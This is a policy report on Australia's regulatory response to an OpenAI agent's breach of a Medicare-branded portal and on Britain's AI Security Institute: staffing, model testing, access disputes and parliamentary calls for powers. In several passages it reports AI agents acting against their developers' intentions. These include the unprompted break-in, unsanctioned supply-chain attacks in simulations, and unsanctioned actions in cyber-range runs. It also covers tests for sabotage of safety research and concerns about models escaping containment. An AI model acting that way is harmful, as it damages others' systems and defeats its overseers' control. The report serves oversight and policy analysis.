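On 10 November, 47 days later, the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The government had taken about sixteen months to answer the Senate committee that recommended a law on high-risk AI. Public anger partly explains the speed. This was the first known incident of its kind in Australia, it affected a government website carrying the Medicare name, and the company had taken nearly three months to report it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary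 committee in October, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. After that, few people were likely to defend leaving such reports to a company's discretion.

The review also had a decision to inform, and anger alone doesn't usually produce a policy in seven weeks. On 15 July, before OpenAI had told Australia anything, the government set up an Office of AI to "design and legislate" a national AI standard, according to PM&C's *Office of AI*. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* listed developing those standards among the review's purposes. The reviewers were therefore advising on a law that their own department was already preparing, whereas the Advisory Body's nominees would have advised on guardrails that ministers were about to drop.

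It also helped that the reviewers worked for the people who would receive the report. Agencies that had to carry out the recommendations could object while the department was still drafting, so the Prime Minister did not need another round of consultation before accepting the recommendations. An outside panel would have struggled to do the same, and would probably have spent its first few weeks getting security clearances.

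The wording of the recommendations also made them easy to accept. One is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, another is that it "explore options" for timely reporting, and a third is that it "continue to encourage" frontier companies to set up research and safety work in Australia. A government can accept advice to consider something without committing to do it. By the test of usable advice, these recommendations are rather weak because they name the government as the actor but leave the action and the threshold open.

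The government then did more than they required, promising mandatory reporting rather than just considering it, along with a regulator to enforce it. This suggests that ministers had largely made up their minds, and that the review gave them official support for the policy when they announced it. They could cite its finding that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate, and its argument that companies under commercial pressure to move fast need equally strong incentives for safety. The incident may have changed the policy more than the review did. The Office of AI's description of its task mentions data centres' energy and water use and Australian creators' copyright, but not model testing or incident reporting.

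Doing the review quickly made it less independent, because Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and the institute all helped to review a response in which they had taken part. The reviewers still criticised how agencies shared information. But the government at first released only the recommendations, so nobody outside government could check the claim by the defence minister, Richard Marles, that the report showed Australia's cyber agencies to be "among the best in the world". PM&C has since published the report.

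### The planned regulator

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that AI companies would have to follow "mandatory" safeguards to operate in Australia, The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). A new regulator would enforce them. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, assess risks, undergo third-party evaluation and continually disclose their safety frameworks. They would also have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

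Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the regulator could penalise a company that broke these duties, refused independent assessments of its models or was slow to report a cyber incident. Officials said the institute would carry out the assessments. If parliament passes the plan, a company could be fined for refusing one. That would be a large change for the institute, which has had to rely on agreements with the labs.

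None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and when it announced the regulator it had not disclosed how large the penalties would be. Several definitions also need work. Government documents describe frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the American network ABC News. A company could not tell from this whether its model was covered, whereas California's law sets a numerical threshold. The Australian legislation also needs a deadline to define "rapidly". OpenAI's email came at least 29 days after its security team had recorded the breach, and without a deadline a company could argue that it had spent that time investigating.

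The rules would also apply only to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, but an agent can attack an Australian server from anywhere, even if the company running it has no Australian customers. Criminal law might cover some of these cases, but it isn't clear that the Medicare breach broke any existing Australian law. Offences of this kind often depend on what a person knew or intended, and that test is hard to apply when nobody told the agent to break in. The review suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would punish a company for harm done by its model if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government has accepted that recommendation, but again only as an option to consider.

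The European Union already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and California already requires incident reports, so Albanese was too generous in calling Australia "the first mover in this space". Australia's plan would still be unusual, because a country that hosts no frontier developer would be asking foreign companies to submit to tests by its own institute. Those companies could release their models elsewhere. The review advised the government to attract more of their research to Australia so that it would have more leverage over them, but a government that has worked to attract a laboratory may be slower to fine it.

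### The institute's new position

The Office of AI has taken over the work closest to ministers. In November 2025, officials told ministers that the institute would be a key element of Australia's approach to regulating AI. Since July 2026, however, the Prime Minister's department has led the design of the standards, in consultation with the industry department, which includes the institute as one of its branches. The institute's advice on what makes a model safe now has to pass through its division and department before it reaches the people drafting the law.

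In some respects this is an improvement. The Office now needs technical answers from the institute by a deadline, such as how to define a frontier model or which test results a company should hand over. The Office also has the Prime Minister's authority behind it when it asks other agencies to cooperate, which the institute has never had. But the Office must also "unlock AI training in Australia", and strict testing rules could deter some of the companies it hopes will build data centres there. The institute has no public platform of its own from which to object if the Office weakens the rules for that reason.

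The institute's more immediate problem is its capacity. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set skill requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Assessing frontier models under a penalty regime is much more demanding than joining an international exercise, because a company facing a fine will contest the method and may take the regulator to court. The government set the institute's budget at A$7.9 million a year in December 2025, when the branch was meant to advise other agencies. Nearly eleven months later, the government announced that the institute would also assess the models of frontier companies operating in Australia.

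## Britain's AI Security Institute: recruitment, pay and technical work

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and roughly fifteen times the budget of Australia's institute, which is due to assess frontier models on A$7.9 million a year. It has these resources even though, like Australia's institute, it is part of a government department and has no legislation of its own. It got permission to bypass the civil service's normal recruitment rules so that it could hire senior specialists.

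### From taskforce to institute in seven months

Rishi Sunak's government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with about £100 million in initial funding. It appointed an outside chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The Taskforce also had a sponsor in Downing Street, Henry de Zoete, then the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. He led both Britain's work on the Bletchley Park summit and the creation of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Henry de Zoete*. The institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, had run the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

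None of this needed a new law, because British ministers can create a team inside a department, fund it from the department's budget and appoint a chair from outside. The institute began as such a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* still described it as a DSIT directorate in 2025. This made it quick to set up. Between October 2023 and February 2024 it hired 23 researchers and began testing models before release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Britain went from announcing a taskforce to testing unreleased models in about the time Australia's industry department took to shortlist 12 part-time advisers.

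The drawback is that a prime minister can move or close the institute as easily as Sunak created it. It survived the change from Conservative to Labour government in July 2024, probably because by then it had staff, test results and working relationships with developers, none of which Australia's Advisory Body had. De Zoete left Downing Street that month and returned in March 2026 as a part-time civil servant. He had earlier spent years advising a Conservative minister and had been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to leave the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Five months after his return, he became the institute's director under a Labour prime minister, so the institute does not seem to have become one party's project.

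### Budget and headcount

DSIT (2026) reported in its annual report and accounts for the year to March 2026 that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a 2026 job advertisement for the institute's director, lists about 200 staff in total, including those working on policy, operations and national security. The technical team has roughly tripled since May 2024, when it had just over 30 researchers.

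The institute's budget has not grown in the same way. DSIT's research and development plans gave it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of 9 per cent followed by a freeze. Inflation will reduce the value of that funding further, and it has to cover computing power and outside research as well as salaries. These plans may already be out of date, because they came before the AI package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which the government presented partly as a way to keep the country safe from threats.

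### Hiring outside the normal rules

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates their recruitment, may make exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the civil service justify them. The institute approached the Commission in 2024. It wanted to hire people whom AI companies were also trying to hire, and who were used to starting work about a week after applying.

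The two organisations worked out a new procedure, which the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes:

1. DSIT made a business case that the team had to start work urgently and needed AI skills that it could not find elsewhere in government.
2. The Commission granted a "class approval", which let the institute fill a small number of posts of a specified type without asking about each person.
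3. The institute put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, which the approval required.
4. It reported its appointments to the Commission, which checked that it had kept to the conditions.
5. After the pilot had gone well, the Commission raised the number of exceptions that DSIT could use.

The Commission also publishes the names of people appointed this way in the senior civil service's second pay band or above. This is an important safeguard because employers can more easily hire their friends when they skip open competition. The Commission has since offered the same procedure to other organisations. It considers the pilot a success, but it helped design the scheme, and its account contains no figures on how long hiring took or how many candidates the institute rejected.

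Candidates still go through a selection process, although the exemption removed the open competition. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and then have two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. That would be hard to complete in a week. For non-technical jobs, the institute follows the civil service's interview requirements but doesn't require answers in the rigid formats that other departments often use.

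The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, whereas its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. This widens the field of candidates considerably, but security vetting is still an obstacle. The ordinary levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Someone who has just moved to Britain may therefore be able to join the institute but not do its most sensitive work.

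### Pay and fixed terms

The institute pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which counts as salary and can take their pay above normal civil service rates. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) shows the results, listing 15 people the institute appointed between roughly April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as intended), but four are listed as research engineers or software engineers.

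Pay band 2 is normally for directors, who run large parts of a department. Its minimum was due to rise to £105,000 in 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications* (2026). The Commission's list includes anyone whose grade or salary reaches the band, so these engineers presumably earn a director's pay without the rank. The Australian institute's best-paid advertised research jobs pay A$173,000, or about £90,000.

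Frontier AI companies can still pay several times as much, often partly in shares. The institute advertised even its director's post at between £100,000 and £162,500 (AI Security Institute, *Director AISI*, on a public sector jobs site). It cannot match the companies' pay, so it competes on the work itself. It offers researchers access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power and freedom from the pressure to ship a product. It also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to their pensions, though this will probably not attract many people from a company that is about to list its shares. If developers stopped sharing models early, the institute would find it harder to recruit as well as to test.

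All 15 people on the Commission's list had temporary 24-month appointments. Their terms will start to run out around spring 2027, and the institute will have to extend the appointments, find another way to keep the staff, or replace them. Short terms suit a field where technical knowledge dates quickly, and they let people try government without giving up a career elsewhere. They also leave the institute always close to losing people who know how its tests work.

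Departments can also borrow staff on secondment, which means they work for government while still employed by an outside organisation. The Commission's list includes lawyers seconded to the competition regulator and academics seconded to the Foreign Office, but none of the institute's senior appointees were seconded. The institute does use some secondments, which its careers page mentions. Borrowing a tester from an AI company would be much more awkward than borrowing a lawyer, because the tester would be examining either their employer's product or a competitor's.

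The institute's leadership has changed often. Ilott was promoted within DSIT in August 2025, and Adam Beaumont, former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ a year later. In August 2026 de Zoete took over and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Burnikell had been with the organisation from the start, as head of safety in the 2023 Taskforce, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

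The technical leadership changed too. Geoffrey Irving is no longer chief scientist, and Yarin Gal is no longer research director. Jade Leung had been chief technology officer since 2024 and the Prime Minister's AI adviser since August 2025. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Within about fourteen months, the institute had three directors and lost its most senior technologist as a full-time employee. It kept testing and publishing throughout, which suggests it had enough capable people below the top level to cope.

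### Conflicts of interest

People who understand frontier AI well enough to advise a government have often worked for AI companies, invested in them or received job offers from them. A prominent recent British example is Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In 2026 Anthropic, whose models the UK institute tests, appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair.

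ARIA is separate from the institute. It funds ambitious research and does not test models for the government. It has its own act of parliament, under which it laid its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) before Parliament. It also has its own budget, which DSIT (2026) set at £220 million of capital spending for 2026–27, more than three times the institute's allocation.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's two roles "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to them, how it had protected confidence in ARIA's independence, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would ever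 consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, where a person stays out of decisions that affect their other interests. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

Her question about recusal is the hardest to answer. Clifford could leave the room when ARIA discussed a grant involving Anthropic, which would deal with the obvious cases. But much of ARIA's research concerns AI or uses it, so he might have to leave often. Recusal also does little about general knowledge. The chair of a research funder learns which ideas look promising long before anyone publishes them, and he can't forget this when he goes to his other job. Governments do need people with Clifford's experience, and none of this shows that he has misused anything, but it does suggest that his two part-time roles may be hard to combine, even if each looks manageable on its own.

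A researcher on a two-year term at the institute may well be looking for a job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind afterwards, and so has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The institute's publications show little sign of this. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted the same kind of attack during one of the institute's own tests. But outsiders cannot see what the institute decides not to publish, so its published criticism is only partial reassurance.

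### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's technical work includes its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute used pre-release snapshots to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It also ran cybersecurity tests and published the results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

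The cyber evaluation had two parts. The first used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level exercises. No model had completed an exercise at that level before April 2025.

These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. The second part therefore used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking complete control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged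 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and the institute expects it would do better with a higher one.

Mythos Preview failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result showed little about whether it could attack the machinery. In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The successes on Cooling Tower are firmer evidence, because completing it even once shows that the model can do it. They also show that a test result can go out of date without the developer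 announcing a new model.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. It could not say for sure whether the model could break into a well-defended network, because its ranges had no defenders watching and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. These conclusions fit the evidence and are more useful to a minister than a single score.

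The institute's public account of its Mythos Preview tests does not describe what it told Anthropic or ministers about the model. The institute usually shares its findings with the developer. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's tests had identified many vulnerabilities in models and that its collaboration with industry allowed information-sharing to reduce risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The director's job includes advising ministers, and the advertisement for the post asked for advice that was "accessible and decision-ready".

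The institute publicly advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access to their systems, configure them securely and keep comprehensive logs, and it pointed them to a certification scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. These steps were specific, though most were good practice long before Mythos Preview. The published account contains no recommendation to government about limits on such models.

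Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions while it was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, in 122 runs of seven models.

### Inspect and the Trends Report

An evaluation is more useful if other people can repeat it. In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, for anyone to use and modify. An evaluator writes a set of tasks, gives the model any tools it needs, such as the ability to run code, and chooses how to score the results. Some answers can be checked automatically, and a second model can mark others. The institute added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024, and later released tools for isolating AI agents from the rest of a computer system and for analysing the agents' long transcripts.

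Governments and companies have to take any safety institute's results partly on trust. Inspect helps with this because other researchers can use the same software to check a method, find mistakes in it and compare models on equal terms. A smaller institute, such as Australia's, can also start from Inspect instead of writing its own software. An institute still has good reasons to share its most sensitive tests less freely than its software. A developer could train a model on published tasks and so inflate its score, and a realistic test of whether a model can help make a weapon might help someone who is trying to make one.

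The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, combines two years of test results to give governments, industry and the public a shared picture of what frontier models can do. According to DIGIT's account of the main figures, models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. Models also completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from below 5 per cent two years earlier. The length of cyber tasks they could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

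A trend is often more useful to a minister than the latest score, because a law takes a year or more to pass and has to fit the models that exist by then. But the figures were soon out of date. The report's headline cyber result was that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. Four months later, Mythos Preview succeeded at that level in nearly three-quarters of attempts. In May 2026 the institute said that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so plans based on the earlier eight-month figure would have allowed too much time.

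### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, and explained why to Parliament in DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*. In a statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would work more closely with defence and intelligence bodies, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other parts of DSIT would handle.

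The timing of the name change made people suspicious. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* noted that the announcement came after controversy over signs that the government was paying less attention to AI safety, and after Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI. Kyle answered that the new name better described what the institute had always done.

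He was mostly right about the technical work. The institute's first published test results, in May 2024, already covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, and the abilities of AI agents. Kyle also kept one subject that many people would call safety, the risk of harm from the models themselves and not just from criminals who misuse them. Research on that risk has since grown. By 2026, the institute's Alignment Project had awarded £27 million to about 60 teams, with help from outside partners.

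The institute also kept studying wider effects on society. Seven months after Kyle's statement, it published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, and in 2026 it studied how AI affects productivity at work and why models flatter their users. The new name changed the institute's public description more than its research. But a future minister who wanted to stop the work on voters could point to Kyle's statement and say that such work was never part of the institute's job.

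### The move to the Cabinet Office

Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, took over the institute and responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The official page *AI Security Institute* confirms that the institute is part of the Cabinet Office, although the institute's own website still placed it in DSIT at the end of November.

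Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Unlike the 2023 Taskforce that became the institute, it leads the government's overall AI strategy and is supposed to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. Leung, the institute's vice-chair, also advises the new Taskforce on security, which creates at least one direct link between the people who test models and the people who promote their use.

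The reorganisation worried some members of the House of Lords. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, said that a change like this would take a year to settle and that "12 months is an eternity in AI", Computer Weekly reported. He asked for reassurance that the institute would keep up its momentum. The institute published several evaluations in the following months, and its testing did not visibly slow down. In September, however, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members would be away. The committee had made the request in July, when the institute lost its parent department, and de Zoete had been director for only a few weeks when it complained.

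The move could make it easier for the institute's advice to reach a prime minister, since it no longer has to pass through a separate technology department. It also puts the institute in the same department as the officials who are spreading AI through the civil service, and they may not welcome a warning about a model they have just bought. On 30 November the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

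## Britain's AI Security Institute: access to models and influence on ministers

The UK institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that made it agrees. In autumn 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. A committee of MPs then called for statutory powers, and the institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham responded the next day, but mostly with proposals that place no duty on any company.

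### What a developer can refuse

Under voluntary access, the developer decides what to fix after the institute's tests and when to release the model. Ministers regard this arrangement as a success. According to a government answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before release. Voluntary access is also quick, because no law has to define which models are covered or how long a test may take.

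The institute cannot make a developer fix a fault, report an incident or delay a release. It also has no right to see models that a company uses only internally, such as the agent behind Australia's Medicare breach.

In May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended that the government name developers who withheld models from testing. The recommendation was in a report accompanied by *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. This mild remedy would need no new law, but it works only if the publicity embarrasses the company. A company would have little reason to be embarrassed if it could say that its own government had asked it to withhold the model.

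### The 17-day interruption

In June 2026 the institute's access still looked secure. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that it was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, before release, according to Parallel Parliament. By September Anthropic had withheld a newer model. The Financial Times reported the decision, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

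On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Burnham had met President Trump in New York two days before the report. In a speech at the United Nations that month, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI standards, hours after Trump had told the same gathering that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

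Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Press accounts did not identify any model that OpenAI had withheld from the institute.

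A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared their models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported the same explanation. This is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software weaknesses, since defenders benefit from a head start and each extra organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. But the official also gave the reason "because they're American companies" and described the review as standing policy for every new frontier model. If so, British testers can expect to wait each time, and a delay of a few weeks can use up all the time before release.

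Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's on 11 October, which revealed that the Trump administration had reversed its request. British testers waited longer than that for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had already withheld it when Politico published. The end date is also uncertain, because the Telegraph reported that companies were free to share models again, and they may not have done so by then.

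Nobody gave an official reason for the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work, and noted that two days earlier Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. American agencies may also have finished their review, or British officials may have persuaded the White House. If the agencies had only finished a review, the delay could recur with each release, whereas a change of stance might allow testing of later models without delay until the stance changed again.

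Either way, Britain regained access because the White House withdrew an objection. A British law requiring access might not have helped much. Anthropic would have faced a legal demand from Britain and a request from the US government, which had used its powers earlier in the year to stop the company releasing models to foreign nationals. Anthropic would probably have complied with the US request. Britain could have threatened to keep the model off its market, but much of the harm would have fallen on British businesses and public services.

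### The law that Labour promised

Labour had planned to write the institute's access to models into law. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's programme, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not name a bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation.

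Keir Starmer's government at first planned a short bill that, the Guardian reported in 2025, would have required companies to give the institute their large language models for testing. Ministers delayed it that winter, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June 2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. This delayed any legislation by at least a year and tied a fairly narrow proposal on testing to a bitter dispute between technology companies and the creative industries. Kyle moved to another department that September.

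Starmer's government never introduced the bill, and ministers stopped promising it. In a June 2026 debate, a peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He attributed this to a fear of impeding growth, which fits the Guardian's account.

The institute's good reputation may have made it easier for ministers to delay AI legislation. When peers asked about legislation in July 2025, Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that the government took safety seriously and had formed the institute for that reason, according to Parallel Parliament. He described how it tested companies' models and helped them to build in safety measures. This was true, but it didn't answer the question about legislation. While voluntary testing appears to work, ministers have a reason to keep it voluntary,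 at least until a developer refuses to take part.

The government also answered that regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. This argument, like the Australian Productivity Commission's similar one, is weakest for general-purpose models. Someone who uses one to attack a computer network is not a regulated user, and the harm may come before any regulator is involved.

Burnham's government inherited the question and was slow to settle it. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied within a week that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but had published an article in the Times. He added that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under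 consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks to address.

### *Guardrails for growth*

Parliament's committees had fewer doubts. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for an AI safety law and an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). Byrne's committee opened its own inquiry on 13 October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the institute and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens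 major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, 36 days after that hearing. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The committee called the institute's work "invaluable", but stressed that the institute "is not a regulator" and depends on voluntary cooperation.

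Four of the ten gaps that the committee identified concern powers that the institute lacks:

- **Access to models.** The committee wants statutory powers, so that access no longer depends on a developer's consent.
- **Verification.** It wants independent checks of companies' safety claims. At present a developer can choose what evidence to show outsiders. Byrne later complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.
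- **Incident reporting.** It wants reporting to be mandatory. No British law would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner if the portal had been British.
- **Power to halt.** It wants the state to be able to restrict or stop a model's deployment. The committee treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a separate problem because they are hard to control after release. For these, a power to stop is useful only before publication.

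The committee also recommends controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release, because testing just before a public launch comes too late if a company has already used a model for months to write code or run experiments. It also wants enforceable containment to keep models from escaping the systems they run in.

The first gap on the committee's list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, which affects most of the other gaps. An official with the power to stop a release would still need to know how much help with a cyberattack is too much, and a company would want to know before spending heavily on a model. The committee thinks the government should make these decisions, with input from researchers and accountability to Parliament. That is sensible, but *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, explains that researchers still disagree about which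 risks are real and how likely they are. Waiting for them to agree could delay the government's decisions for a long time.

The committee also recommended a general duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside other measures, including digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Under a general duty, Parliament would not have to set a technical threshold for every danger, and courts could judge whether a company had done enough. But companies would know less about what the law required until a case reached court.

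The committee answered the worry about growth by arguing that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. It cited estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. This figure doesn't show how much of the gain depends on regulation, and neither does the A$116 billion figure that the Australian Productivity Commission used to argue the other side.

The committee's hardest problem is jurisdiction because, as it acknowledges, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models beyond the reach of British law. By convention, the government replies to a Commons committee within two months, so its formal answer is due in mid-January 2027.

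### Should the tester have powers?

Ministers say the institute's job is to build evidence for government decisions, and there are good reasons why someone else should make those decisions. Companies are likely to show more to a tester that cannot fine them. Their engineers can discuss a fault they only partly understand with the institute's researchers without first asking a lawyer whether the conversation might be used against the company. The institute also recruits people who want to study models, and some of them would probably leave if they had to spend their time defending penalty notices in court.

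A regulator that also tests models has some reason to play down later evidence that it was wrong to approve one. A separate tester can publish that evidence more freely, although the UK institute's freedom to do so depends on ministers.

The opposing argument is that companies and ministers can ignore advice from a body without powers. The institute might tell a developer and the government that a model is dangerous, and the developer could release it anyway. The institute's need for goodwill could also make it more cautious than a regulator, because a company that dislikes a published finding can be slower to share its next model. ControlAI wants an independent regulator built on the institute. This would avoid a long search for specialists, because no other public body in Britain has as much experience of testing frontier models.

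The September episode weakens the argument from goodwill, because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 after years of cooperating with the institute. Parliament could still leave penalties and bans to a regulator, and give the institute a right to see models and a right to a public answer from ministers or companies. Britain already investigates plane crashes in roughly this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch sits inside the transport department and can demand evidence, but it does not punish airlines. Organisations that receive its safety recommendations must explain what they will do about them. The institute would have more trouble getting to a model on a server in California than crash inspectors usually have getting to wreckage.

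Australia plans a similar division, which would be easier to staff at Britain's larger institute. On balance, the separation seems worth keeping, but the argument for it only justifies withholding the power to punish from the tester, not making the tester ask permission to see the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access. It could help set requirements for private testing firms, which the UK Accreditation Service would then certify. That would give the institute influence that no developer could withdraw. But ministers would not learn from it what the next frontier model can do, which is the information they can least easily get elsewhere.

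### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on Sunday 29 November. The next day he read two passages of it to the Liaison Committee, the select committee chairs who question the Prime Minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

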